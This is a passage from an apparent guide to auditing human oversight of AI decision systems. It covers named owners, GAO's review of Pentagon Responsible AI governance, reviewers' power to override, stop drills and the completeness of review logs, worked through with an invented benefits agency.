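| Watch overall performance | "AI governance board" | The data team thought the supplier did it, and the supplier thought the data team did |
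| Receive alarms | Project manager | He left seven months ago |
| Stop the system | Head of operations | She knew, but the IT desk thought only the supplier could do it |
| Answer appeals | Appeals manager | Everyone agreed |

Three duties pass and three fail, though some failures are more serious than others. The agency could correct the IT desk's mistake with one email, but nobody watches overall performance, and fixing that will take staff time.

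### Minutes and staffing records

People tend to describe how things are supposed to work, so the third test checks their answers against records. For a committee, the auditor requests the charter, compares the past two years of meetings with the promised schedule, and reads what the members decided. A committee fails if it has no charter, if it stopped meeting without handing its work to anyone, or if it met regularly but never discussed the system. Before reporting a gap, the auditor should check whether another body took over the work and, if so, read that body's minutes.

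The invented agency's governance board is supposed to meet monthly under its charter, but it met four times in the past year. It discussed the benefits system once, to approve a press statement.

Meeting minutes can show that a group is active without showing that oversight is taking place. For its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the DoD Inspector General obtained meeting records for a working group on AI strategy. They showed two sessions in spring 2024, with people from 44 organisations, and a plan for developing measures of progress. But the group had not yet reported to the senior council, and the inspector general believed the council would not be fully informed without that report.

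To check staffing, the auditor needs the number of authorised posts, the date each vacancy began, any acting appointments and a list of leavers to compare with the names from the first test. How long a post can acceptably stay vacant depends on the duty. If someone should check performance every month, a post that is empty for two months with no substitute has caused at least one missed check. If an acting holder did the checks and kept records, the vacancy is not a failure.

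### GAO's audit of the Pentagon

In October 2026 GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the US Department of Defense's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set six tenets for it, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. The plan assigns central guidance to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) and leaves most of the execution to the department's components, such as the military services, which must find their own staff and resources.

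The department had assigned these lines of effort to particular organisations and offices. One of the first it completed was for components to designate or hire Responsible AI leads. Yet in April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, the CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

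Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed 10 components (five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command) and asked each about one use of AI. All 10 had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. Six had identified risks in operating their system.

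Two other results are more worrying. Four respondents said that none of their system's requirements were aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said that someone would.

"Don't know" may mean that nobody is responsible for a duty, but here it may also mean that the team had not yet planned its monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An auditor could tell which explanation applies by asking who will decide on monitoring, and by when. Czyz also said the department had signalled that the tenets should be followed in a memo, not a formal instruction, so a project that departed from them had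 not necessarily broken a binding rule.

GAO's findings about the programme's central body, the Responsible AI Working Council, are firmer. The council has been the permanent forum for coordinating this work since May 2021, but CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, citing other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, had difficulty getting other components' practices while building their own governance structure. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

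The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which supports the components, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The department had authorised the posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials said the true number was probably higher. The components do most of the work, but the vacancies limit how much help they can get from the division. Survey respondents said that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply Responsible AI.

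In August 2025 the CDAO also moved down a level, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that this signalled less focus on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. A longer reporting line is weak evidence by itself, and weaker than the seven empty posts, because an owner can keep real authority at a lower rank.

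Earlier audits had found unclear responsibilities. In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not assigned responsibility for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. In 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the directive setting out the CDAO's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The CDAO's staff and the department's information office said the lack of policy had caused confusion about who did what. The directive existed by the time of GAO's 2026 audit.

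GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency in a charter and address the division's workforce needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026. The department agreed with both new recommendations by email. On 22 October GAO told NPR that the department had not yet implemented either.

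Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, had complained in January of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and argued that moving too slowly was the greater risk. That is a fair objection to committees that have to approve everything. It is less persuasive against a charter, which can be short, or against a council that exists to share solutions, because the Air Force team lost help when the council stopped meeting.

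GAO cautioned that its 10 cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers out of 10 would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The findings on the council, the vacancies and the unfinished work concern one central programme, so they don't depend on this sample. They are based on the office's records and on interviews with its officials, who had little reason to exaggerate their own office's shortcomings.

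### Following one incident

In the fourth test, the auditor traces a real incident from the first alarm to the decision. The auditor should choose the incident, preferably from complaints or helpline records. An official incident register contains only problems that somebody recognised and reported, so it can miss alarms that got lost.

For each handover, the auditor records who held the problem, for how long, and what power they had to deal with it. Email and ticket timestamps are more reliable than memory. The auditor should also record how long the organisation took to tell the people affected, because this delay has become a particular problem with AI agents.

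At the invented agency, the system began to count some claimants' wages twice after an employer changed its payroll software.

| Who held the problem | Working days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline | 1 | Noticed four similar complaints and emailed the project manager |
| Nobody | 4 | The message sat in the departed manager's mailbox until the helpline tried the IT desk |
| IT desk | 3 | Logged a "data query" and sent it to the supplier |
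| Supplier | 7 | Confirmed the fault and replied that suspension was the agency's decision |
| IT desk | 1 | Found out that the head of operations could decide |
| Head of operations | 2 | Suspended all recommendations based on wages |

The decision took 18 working days, including the 16 it took for the problem to reach someone who could make it. Caseworkers reviewed 10,800 recommendations in that time, although only those based on wages were at risk. The delays match the earlier results. The alarm went to a man who had left, and then to an IT desk whose staff thought only the supplier could stop the system.

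The auditor can judge whether 18 days is too long by comparing it with how long the harm takes to occur. This agency stops a payment five working days after a caseworker confirms the recommendation. A decision within five days could have protected every claimant whose case came up after the first alarm, so the agency fails the test. An agency also fails if the alarm never reaches anyone with the power to act, or if a handover leaves no record. Some delay is reasonable, because staff need to check that a fault is real. The supplier may well have needed seven days to diagnose this one, but the head of operations could have suspended the recommendations in the meantime.

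If the organisation says it has had no incidents, the auditor can agree a drill with a senior official, send a test alarm through the normal channel and time the response. One good result shows only that the channel worked that day, so it makes sense to repeat the drill outside office hours or while the main contact is on leave.

### Whether a named owner becomes a scapegoat

When auditors ask for names, they risk blaming the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers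 can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but investigators had also faulted Uber.

Kasneci and Kasneci nevertheless recommend giving named people end-to-end responsibility for the safety of a deployed system. They also recommend minimum review times, access to the primary evidence, and failure thresholds at which the organisation must withdraw the system. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently. Their paper is a perspective piece that argues for named owners without new data.

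I think that reasoning holds up, provided the names include sufficiently senior people. Elish is concerned about people who carry blame without control. Removing names from the senior duties would not help them, because after a failure the only name on the file would be that of the caseworker who clicked "confirm". One person can have the power to stop a system that depends on a supplier, a data team and a yearly budget, and the duty to ask for more staff, even though no single person controls everything about it.

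Named owners may also become defensive and collect signatures to protect themselves, but this is a smaller problem than an alarm that reaches nobody.

As a final check on each person named, an auditor can therefore ask for the document that grants the person's authority, records of the time and budget set aside for the duty, and any requests for more resources, with the replies. The auditor needs a separate test to find out whether the authority works in practice, for example whether the head of operations can actually stop the system. If an owner asked for help and a superior refused, the finding should go to the superior.

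At the invented agency, the deputy director approved using the system with 3 minutes for each review. If caseworkers miss errors because they lack time, the auditor should address the finding to her. Naming the 20 caseworkers as responsible for the system's accuracy would blame people who have little control over it, which is the mistake Elish warned about.

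## Testing whether reviewers can overrule or stop the system

To override an AI system, reviewers need permission, software that lets them do it, enough information and time to know when they should, and no penalty for doing it. An organisation that says its reviewers can override the system may mean any one of these. Its paperwork usually covers only permission, so the auditor also has to watch reviewers work and follow what happens to their decisions.

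The EDPS lists two of these points among the wrong assumptions that organisations make about human oversight. They assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable tools for overriding the system. If either assumption is false, operators may be "formally involved but functionally unable" to oversee the system.

### Permission to disagree

The auditor first reads the oversight policy, the reviewers' job descriptions and the scheme of delegation, which sets out the decisions each grade of staff may take. Reviewers lack formal authority if they may only "note concerns" or process recommendations while someone else decides.

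Local instructions can take away authority that central policy gives reviewers, as happened in some of the Polish job centres. The auditor should therefore also read team emails and training slides, and ask reviewers in several offices which recommendations they are not allowed to reject. If the answers differ between offices under the same policy, a local manager has probably added a rule.

In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An organisation can have a group that only advises, but it should not count the group's existence as oversight. The auditor should therefore ask what happens if the group objects and the organisation disagrees.

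A rule that a supervisor must approve each override is harder to judge, because it may be a sensible check on a serious decision. To find out, the auditor can ask how often supervisors refuse, how long they take, and whether they also check any recommendations that reviewers accept.

### Whether the software allows it

Some reviewers have the authority to reject a recommendation but cannot do so themselves, because the software has no button for it, their account cannot use the button, or another team must make the change. The auditor can request the software permissions for each role and compare them with the list of reviewers. The auditor should then watch a reviewer override a test case from an ordinary account, without help. A demonstration by the IT department is weaker evidence, because administrators often have permissions that reviewers lack.

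A software change can take this ability away. In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a new border information system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected inaccurate records in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but they had no dedicated way to do so. Managers also told staff to leave personal information out of these reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the incorrect record.

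The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. A low number of reported errors would not have been reassuring, because the Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have known how to report them. ICO did not describe Helios as AI, but an AI reviewer could lose the power to correct an output in the same way, so an auditor should repeat the override test after every major software change.

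Auditors should also check what happens after a reviewer overrides the system, since an override matters only if it changes the outcome for the person affected. AESIA recommends that the system record both its own proposal and the action the responsible person took. An auditor can use these records to select a sample of overrides and check whether the payment system, the letters sent out and the system's next run reflect the reviewer's decisions.

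At the invented benefits agency, the auditor traced 40 recommendations that caseworkers had rejected three months earlier. Payments continued in 37 cases. In the other three, the system flagged the same claim again the next month, and a second caseworker, who could not see the earlier rejection, confirmed the flag. One of the three claimants had since started a better-paid job, so the second decision was right. The other two claimants' circumstances had not changed, but the override had lasted only a month. The agency could fix this by showing earlier rejections on the screen.

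### Enough information and time

In the Polish job centres, advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the system. The EDPS adds that the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the individual job seeker.

An auditor can give a reviewer a past case and ask for the evidence for and against the system's recommendation. It is a bad sign if the reviewer can find only the score, or has to open several other programs to reach the documents. The auditor should also ask for an example of a recommendation the reviewer would reject, because reviewers who feel unqualified to challenge a complex system may defer to it even when they have the whole file.

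The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. According to the EDPS, an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. The auditor can ask experienced reviewers to work through ordinary files without a time limit, then compare the time they take with the time the roster allows. If a proper reading took 6 minutes at the invented agency, caseworkers would have time for only half of their cases.

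### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Reviewers who have permission to override the system, a working override button and the full case file may still avoid overriding if it takes more effort than accepting the recommendation. The design favours acceptance if reviewers must write a reason to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click.

Suppose that confirming a recommendation at the invented agency takes 10 seconds and rejecting one takes 130, because the caseworker has to write an explanation. A caseworker who confirms all 30 recommendations has 170 seconds left to read each file, while one who rejects 10 has 130. Rejecting recommendations therefore leaves caseworkers less time to look for other errors.

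The auditor can compare the effort of accepting and rejecting the system's output by counting the clicks, text fields and approvals each requires, and timing both until the case is closed. The extra effort of rejecting is often justified, because written reasons help the provider correct the system and protect the reviewer if someone later questions the decision. Rather than abolish them, the organisation can ask for a short reason for both acceptances and rejections, or allow extra time for rejections.

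The Home Office has faced this criticism over Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends the next immigration action staff should consider for a person. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Asian Lite (2024) reported that officials accepted a recommendation by clicking one button and confirming that the case was up to date on other Home Office systems. These findings date from 2024, so the screens may have changed since.

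The Home Office declined to comment on whether this created a bias towards acceptance, but stressed that a caseworker had to weigh every recommendation on its merits. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records a fuller answer, which the department gave in a dispute over the release of documents. The department said it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject inappropriate ones. It also said an acceptance had no effect until staff entered the action in the main casework system. ICO accepted this account after seeing the user guides, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold information and did not examine how officials behaved.

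The department's last point is plausible. If officials must enter an accepted action in a second system, accepting may take longer overall than writing a sentence of explanation. Auditors would have to time both routes to the end to find out. The department and Privacy International may also mean different things by targets. Privacy International referred to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", and an office with no target for acceptances can still have one for cases completed, which gives officials a reason to take the quicker route.

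Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the case the organisation took to the ICO in August 2025. Privacy International argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. The complaint also covers a tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools the Home Office was trialling or using.

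### What happens to people who disagree

Reviewers may also hold back because they expect to face consequences for an override, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The EDPS treats this fear as itself a loss of authority. Reviewers who accept a wrong recommendation can at least blame the system, but they can't do that if they reject a correct one.

The auditor should read the performance targets, bonus rules and appraisal forms, looking for any measure of agreement with the system. The auditor should then list the reviewers who overrode it most often in the past two years and find out what happened to them, such as whether they got worse appraisals than colleagues with similar caseloads or their contracts ended early. People who have left are worth interviewing because they can speak more freely. With only 20 caseworkers, as in the invented agency, one bad appraisal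 proves little, and the person may have made poor overrides. The auditor has to look at the overridden cases before calling the appraisal a penalty for disagreeing with the system.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, used it for older people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance programme. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and later tightened the target to 1%.

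For a projected stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about 5 hours. An employee who thought a patient needed one more day would have missed either target on that case. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, the employee would have had to shorten someone else's stay to make up for the extra day.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month, alleging that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from nH Predict's projections, even when a patient needed more care. UnitedHealth said the lawsuit had no merit and that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide that helped staff tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

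This reply mainly concerns formal authority. A company can leave every coverage decision to its clinical staff and still penalize employees who depart from the projection. An auditor would need the target documents and the appraisals of staff who missed the target. The auditor would also have to rule out the innocent explanation that managers used the percentage to measure the algorithm's accuracy. In that case, a large gap should have led managers to question the algorithm, and the employees' appraisals should not mention the gap.

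In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence. The ruling did not decide how UnitedHealth had used the tool. The contract claim relies partly on plan documents in which the company told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Auditors can also use such promises as criteria.

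### Running a stop drill

Someone must be able to stop the system when it goes wrong, because overriding one case at a time isn't enough. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever the system's level of autonomy. The organisation also needs a plan for continuing the work while the system is off.

The auditor and a senior official should first agree on what counts as a safe state. For the invented agency, a safe state means that the system makes no new recommendations, no payment stops because of an old one, and caseworkers can handle urgent claims by hand. Payments stop five working days after confirmation, so up to 3,000 reviewed cases are within that period at any time. Some of these claimants are due to lose their payments, and turning off the AI would not prevent that.

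The auditor therefore ran the drill with dummy claims and timed it until the last pending payment stop was on hold. The head of operations gave the order at 10:00. The IT desk called the supplier before finding that the agency had its own switch, and the system stopped making recommendations at 11:05. Nobody had told the finance team, which did not put the confirmed cases on hold until 14:30. The agency's own records would have shown a stop time of 65 minutes, but reaching the safe state took four and a half hours. The hold was in place before the 17:00 payment run, but with the same delay, an order given at 13:00 would have been too late.

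A slow shutdown can be justified. For example, a hospital may need to arrange cover before it turns off a tool that doctors rely on, because an abrupt halt could harm patients. In such cases, the auditor should ask whether staff can at least suspend the riskiest function immediately.

The drill should include the restart. If the invented agency stopped its system for three days, 1,800 cases would pile up. If reviewers cleared them the following week without working extra hours, they would have less than 2 minutes for each review instead of 3. Managers who know this may hesitate to stop the system, so the continuity plan should provide for extra staff or a slower restart.

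### Whether reviewers should be free to override

Overrides can let human mistakes and prejudices back into a decision. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers hired against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90% of the US bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

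People also do not reliably correct a biased system. The EDPS describes experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

These results are evidence against unlimited discretion, but they do not justify removing the override. The other 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, so some reviewers clearly have knowledge that is missing from the algorithm. People are also useful when a system malfunctions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow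 the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The hotline result suggests that an organisation can limit overrides without making them useless. It can require reviewers to justify overrides with evidence in the file, and ask a second person to review a sample of decisions without seeing what the first person decided. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. If managers check only the overrides, reviewers will learn to avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the system. At the invented agency, a second review of 5% of the month's 12,000 cases would add 600 reviews, about one day's work for the team.

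Reviewers whose overrides are often wrong may need training, or a supervisor's approval for each override for a while. The auditor should check that supervisors respond in time for an override to affect the outcome, and that they approve well-supported ones. If supervisors reject even those, the organisation has removed these reviewers' power to override the system, even though it remains in the policy.

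## Testing the records of review

An organisation may give its reviewers the power to override an AI system and still be unable to show that they examined a particular case. The main evidence that they did is the record of each review. Staff sometimes do the work without writing it down, as IRS managers said of their data checks, so a missing record does not prove that nobody looked. But without a record, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer examined the case carefully or just clicked to approve it.

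### What a record should contain

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes deciding what belongs in a decision record by leaving out one item and asking what a reader can no longer do without it. The table applies this method to the review of an AI output.

| Item in the record | What an auditor cannot test without it |
|---|---|
| Case number | Whether every decision has a review behind it |
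| System version | Whether errors began with a software change |
| Output shown to the reviewer | Whether the reviewer agreed with the system |
| Information available at the time | Whether the reviewer could have spotted an error |
| Reviewer | Whether a trained and authorised person decided, and whether problems cluster around one person |
| Times of opening and deciding | Whether the review came before the decision took effect, and how long it took |
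| Decision | Whether the outcome followed the reviewer's choice |
| Reason | What the reviewer relied on |
| Later outcome, such as an appeal | Whether the decision held up |

The record should preserve the information available at the time of the decision, because files change. If a claimant sends in payslips a week later, an auditor who opens the current file will see evidence that the caseworker did not have when making the decision. The record should also identify the system version, since a newer version may give a different answer on the same claim. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists a missing link to the version as a separate fault.

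*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends recording the reviewer's own judgement before the system reveals its recommendation. An auditor could then see how often the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind. This takes extra time, so an organisation might do it only for a sample of cases.

Auditors will rarely find all of this in one place. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reviews published formats for decision logs and finds none that combines the context and logic of a decision with human overrides and time data. Auditors usually have to assemble the record from the AI system's log, the case-management system and the payment system, which is possible only if the three systems share a case number.

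### How long organisations must keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and not, for example, for a system that recommends stopping benefits. Logs for biometric identification must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

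Researchers disagree about what Article 12 implies for such systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy the article where people and AI work together. It proposes also logging oversight checkpoints, changes of authority and who was responsible for the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more narrowly that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to show that effective oversight was possible.

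The narrower view fits the wording better. An auditor who finds no reviewers' names in a benefits log would have a weak case under Article 12, but could still report that the organisation has no evidence of the oversight described in Articles 14 and 26.

Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus postponed these duties without changing the six-month minimum. Providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years, so an auditor may find a full description of how a system should have worked after the logs of what it did have been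 deleted.

Six months is too short for many audits. If the invented benefits agency deleted its logs after six months, an auditor who arrived in January to test the previous year would find almost nothing from before July. The minimum may also not cover entries that caseworkers make in the agency's case-management system, because the AI system does not generate them. A better retention period would cover the time allowed for appeals and legal claims, plus the time an audit takes.

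The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* reached agencies with a memorandum of 21 August 2026. It says that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. Using AI does not by itself create a record. An AI recommendation to stop someone's benefit would probably be a record.

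The guidance could still leave later auditors short of evidence. An audit trail of everything staff do in an AI system does not become a federal record merely because the agency retains it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. Until then, the agency may be free to delete it without an approved retention schedule. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If an agency put AI recommendations in this category, it could delete them after writing the decision letters, and nobody could then compare the letters with the recommendations.

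An agency that did this would be open to challenge. The National Archives also says that records policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of the people affected. Auditors should ask the agency on the first day to suspend deletion, and should also ask how it has classed its AI outputs and audit trails.

Auditors should also ask reviewers about informal use of chatbots. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that agencies need not keep AI material used only for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. A summary that a caseworker relied on in a decision goes beyond personal convenience, but it may exist only in the caseworker's chat history.

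### Completeness

The first test is to match every decision that took effect with a review record. The list of decisions should come from a source that the reviewers don't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a well-protected log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. It recommends matching the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For the invented agency, the auditor can use the AI system's list of recommendations and the payment system's list of stopped payments.

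The agency has 11,640 review records for the month's 12,000 decisions, which suggests that 360 decisions, or 3%, have no record. But if 40 of the records were duplicates, the true number would be 400. The auditor therefore matched the records to the decisions by case number, found no duplicates and confirmed the figure of 360.

Auditors next check where the gaps fall. If they were spread evenly, each caseworker would have 18, or about one per working day, which occasional saving errors could explain. If they all belonged to one caseworker, or all fell on one day, 60% of that caseworker's or that day's 600 decisions would have no record. The overall rate is 3% in all three patterns, but the causes and remedies would be very different.

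At the invented agency, 300 of the missing records belonged to one caseworker and the other 60 were scattered among her 19 colleagues. The 300 were all of her decisions from the last ten working days of the month. The IT desk had moved her to a new account when that period began, and the review log had rejected every entry from it. The caseworker had therefore not neglected the records, but the agency had failed to notice for two weeks that one in 20 reviews had stopped leaving a record. This fits the earlier finding that nobody watched the system's overall performance.

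The auditor still has to word the finding carefully. Zhao and colleagues propose that a single proven exception contradicts a claim about every action. A missing record counts as an exception only if the log that should hold it was complete for that period. The gaps therefore contradict the claim "we keep a record of every review", but not the claim "a caseworker reviews every recommendation". The auditor cannot tell from the log whether a caseworker reviewed the recommendations in the 300 cases, and should look for other traces, such as the caseworker's notes or the times she opened the files.

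### Timing

Brandes points out that a reader can't distinguish an accurate record written long after a decision from a rationalisation. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, an interval that users can change. The invented agency also has a natural limit of five working days, after which the payment stops. A first record made after that is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the case in time to help the claimant. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that an objection logged after the fact shows that somebody heard it, but not that it could have changed anything.

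The auditor should rely on the server's timestamps rather than dates that reviewers type in. Suspicious patterns include dozens of records saved within a minute, entries made at night and a surge of new records shortly before the audit. Each can have an innocent cause. Laptops may upload a day's work together when they reconnect, a log kept in another time zone can make afternoon entries appear to have been made at night, and some staff work overtime. The auditor can usually identify the cause by checking network logs, clock settings and the roster.

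People also add to records for good reasons. US administrative law, as Brandes summarises it, lets an agency elaborate later on its original reason but not supply a new one. Auditors can apply the same distinction, provided the log keeps the original entry.

### Content

Software can easily find blank fields, but it will often accept an uninformative reason. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records and checked them against the required technical format. The check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, including those with an empty answer. Because Brandes planted these faults, the result doesn't show how often real records fail.

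Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had given for restricting content or accounts, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded the explanations before Brandes checked its work, but the results show that a legal duty to give reasons does not guarantee useful ones.

To find copied reasons, an auditor can strip out names, dates and amounts, group the identical passages and count them by reviewer. The auditor can also compare the reasons with the AI system's own explanation. Repetition can be legitimate, because many claims end for the same reason and standard wording helps to keep letters consistent. Varied wording isn't reassuring by itself either, since a chatbot can reword the same empty reason hundreds of times. A better test is whether each reason mentions a fact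 specific to the claim, and whether that fact is in the file.

A matching exercise tests whether the recorded reasons relate to the individual claims. The auditor takes 20 claims with the same kind of recommendation, separates the reasons from the files and removes anything that identifies the claimant. An experienced caseworker then tries to match each set of reasons to its file. Guessing would get one match right on average, so a score near one suggests the reasons contain little about the claims.

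### Integrity

The auditor also needs to know who can edit or delete records. To find out, the auditor requests a list of every account with those permissions, including the supplier's, and then tries to change a test record from an ordinary account and from a supervisor's. Staff need some way to correct mistakes, but the log should keep the original entry next to the correction and show who made the correction and when.

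Numbered records make deletions easier to spot. The invented agency's log had no gaps in its numbering, so the 360 missing records had probably not been deleted. Gaps would not have proved deletion, because many databases also skip a number when a save fails.

Suppliers may offer digitally signed logs as a solution. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records for AI agents and explains their limits. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true or complete. It also does not stop anyone from deleting the whole record. A copy held outside the team that runs the system protects better against deletion.

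A record of review can be complete, made on time and unaltered, but still false. To test it, the auditor has to compare it with outside evidence, such as the claimant's documents or a record that the reviewer doesn't control.

### Redoing a sample of decisions

In a re-performance test, a second expert receives the record and the documents it cites, with the original decision and reason hidden, and tries to reach a decision. The auditor notes separately whether the record contained enough information to decide and whether the expert agreed with the reviewer. Disagreement may mean that the reviewer made a mistake or that the case was a close call, so a third person should look at it.

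If the AI system is usually right, an expert will usually agree even with a reviewer who confirmed everything without reading it. The test is therefore better for judging the records than for judging the reviewers' attention, which auditors can test by planting errors.

The number of records to redo depends on how high a failure rate the auditor needs to rule out. If a share *p* of all records is faulty, the probability of finding at most *k* faulty ones in a random sample of *n* is

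P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* records out of *n*. The auditor looks for a sample in which this probability is below 5% when *p* is 5%. So good a result would then be unlikely if the true failure rate were 5% or more, which is what auditors mean by 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

With no failures, the formula reduces to 0.95 to the power *n*. This is 0.051 for 58 records, slightly above the 0.05 threshold, and 0.0485 for 59. A sample of 59 records without a failure therefore supports a failure rate under 5%. To allow for one failure, the auditor needs 93 records, for which the probability is just under 0.05.

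The auditor must choose between these plans before starting. If the auditor instead starts with 59 records and extends the sample to 93 whenever one fails, the records have two chances to pass. At a true failure rate of 5%, they would wrongly pass about 7.5% of the time.

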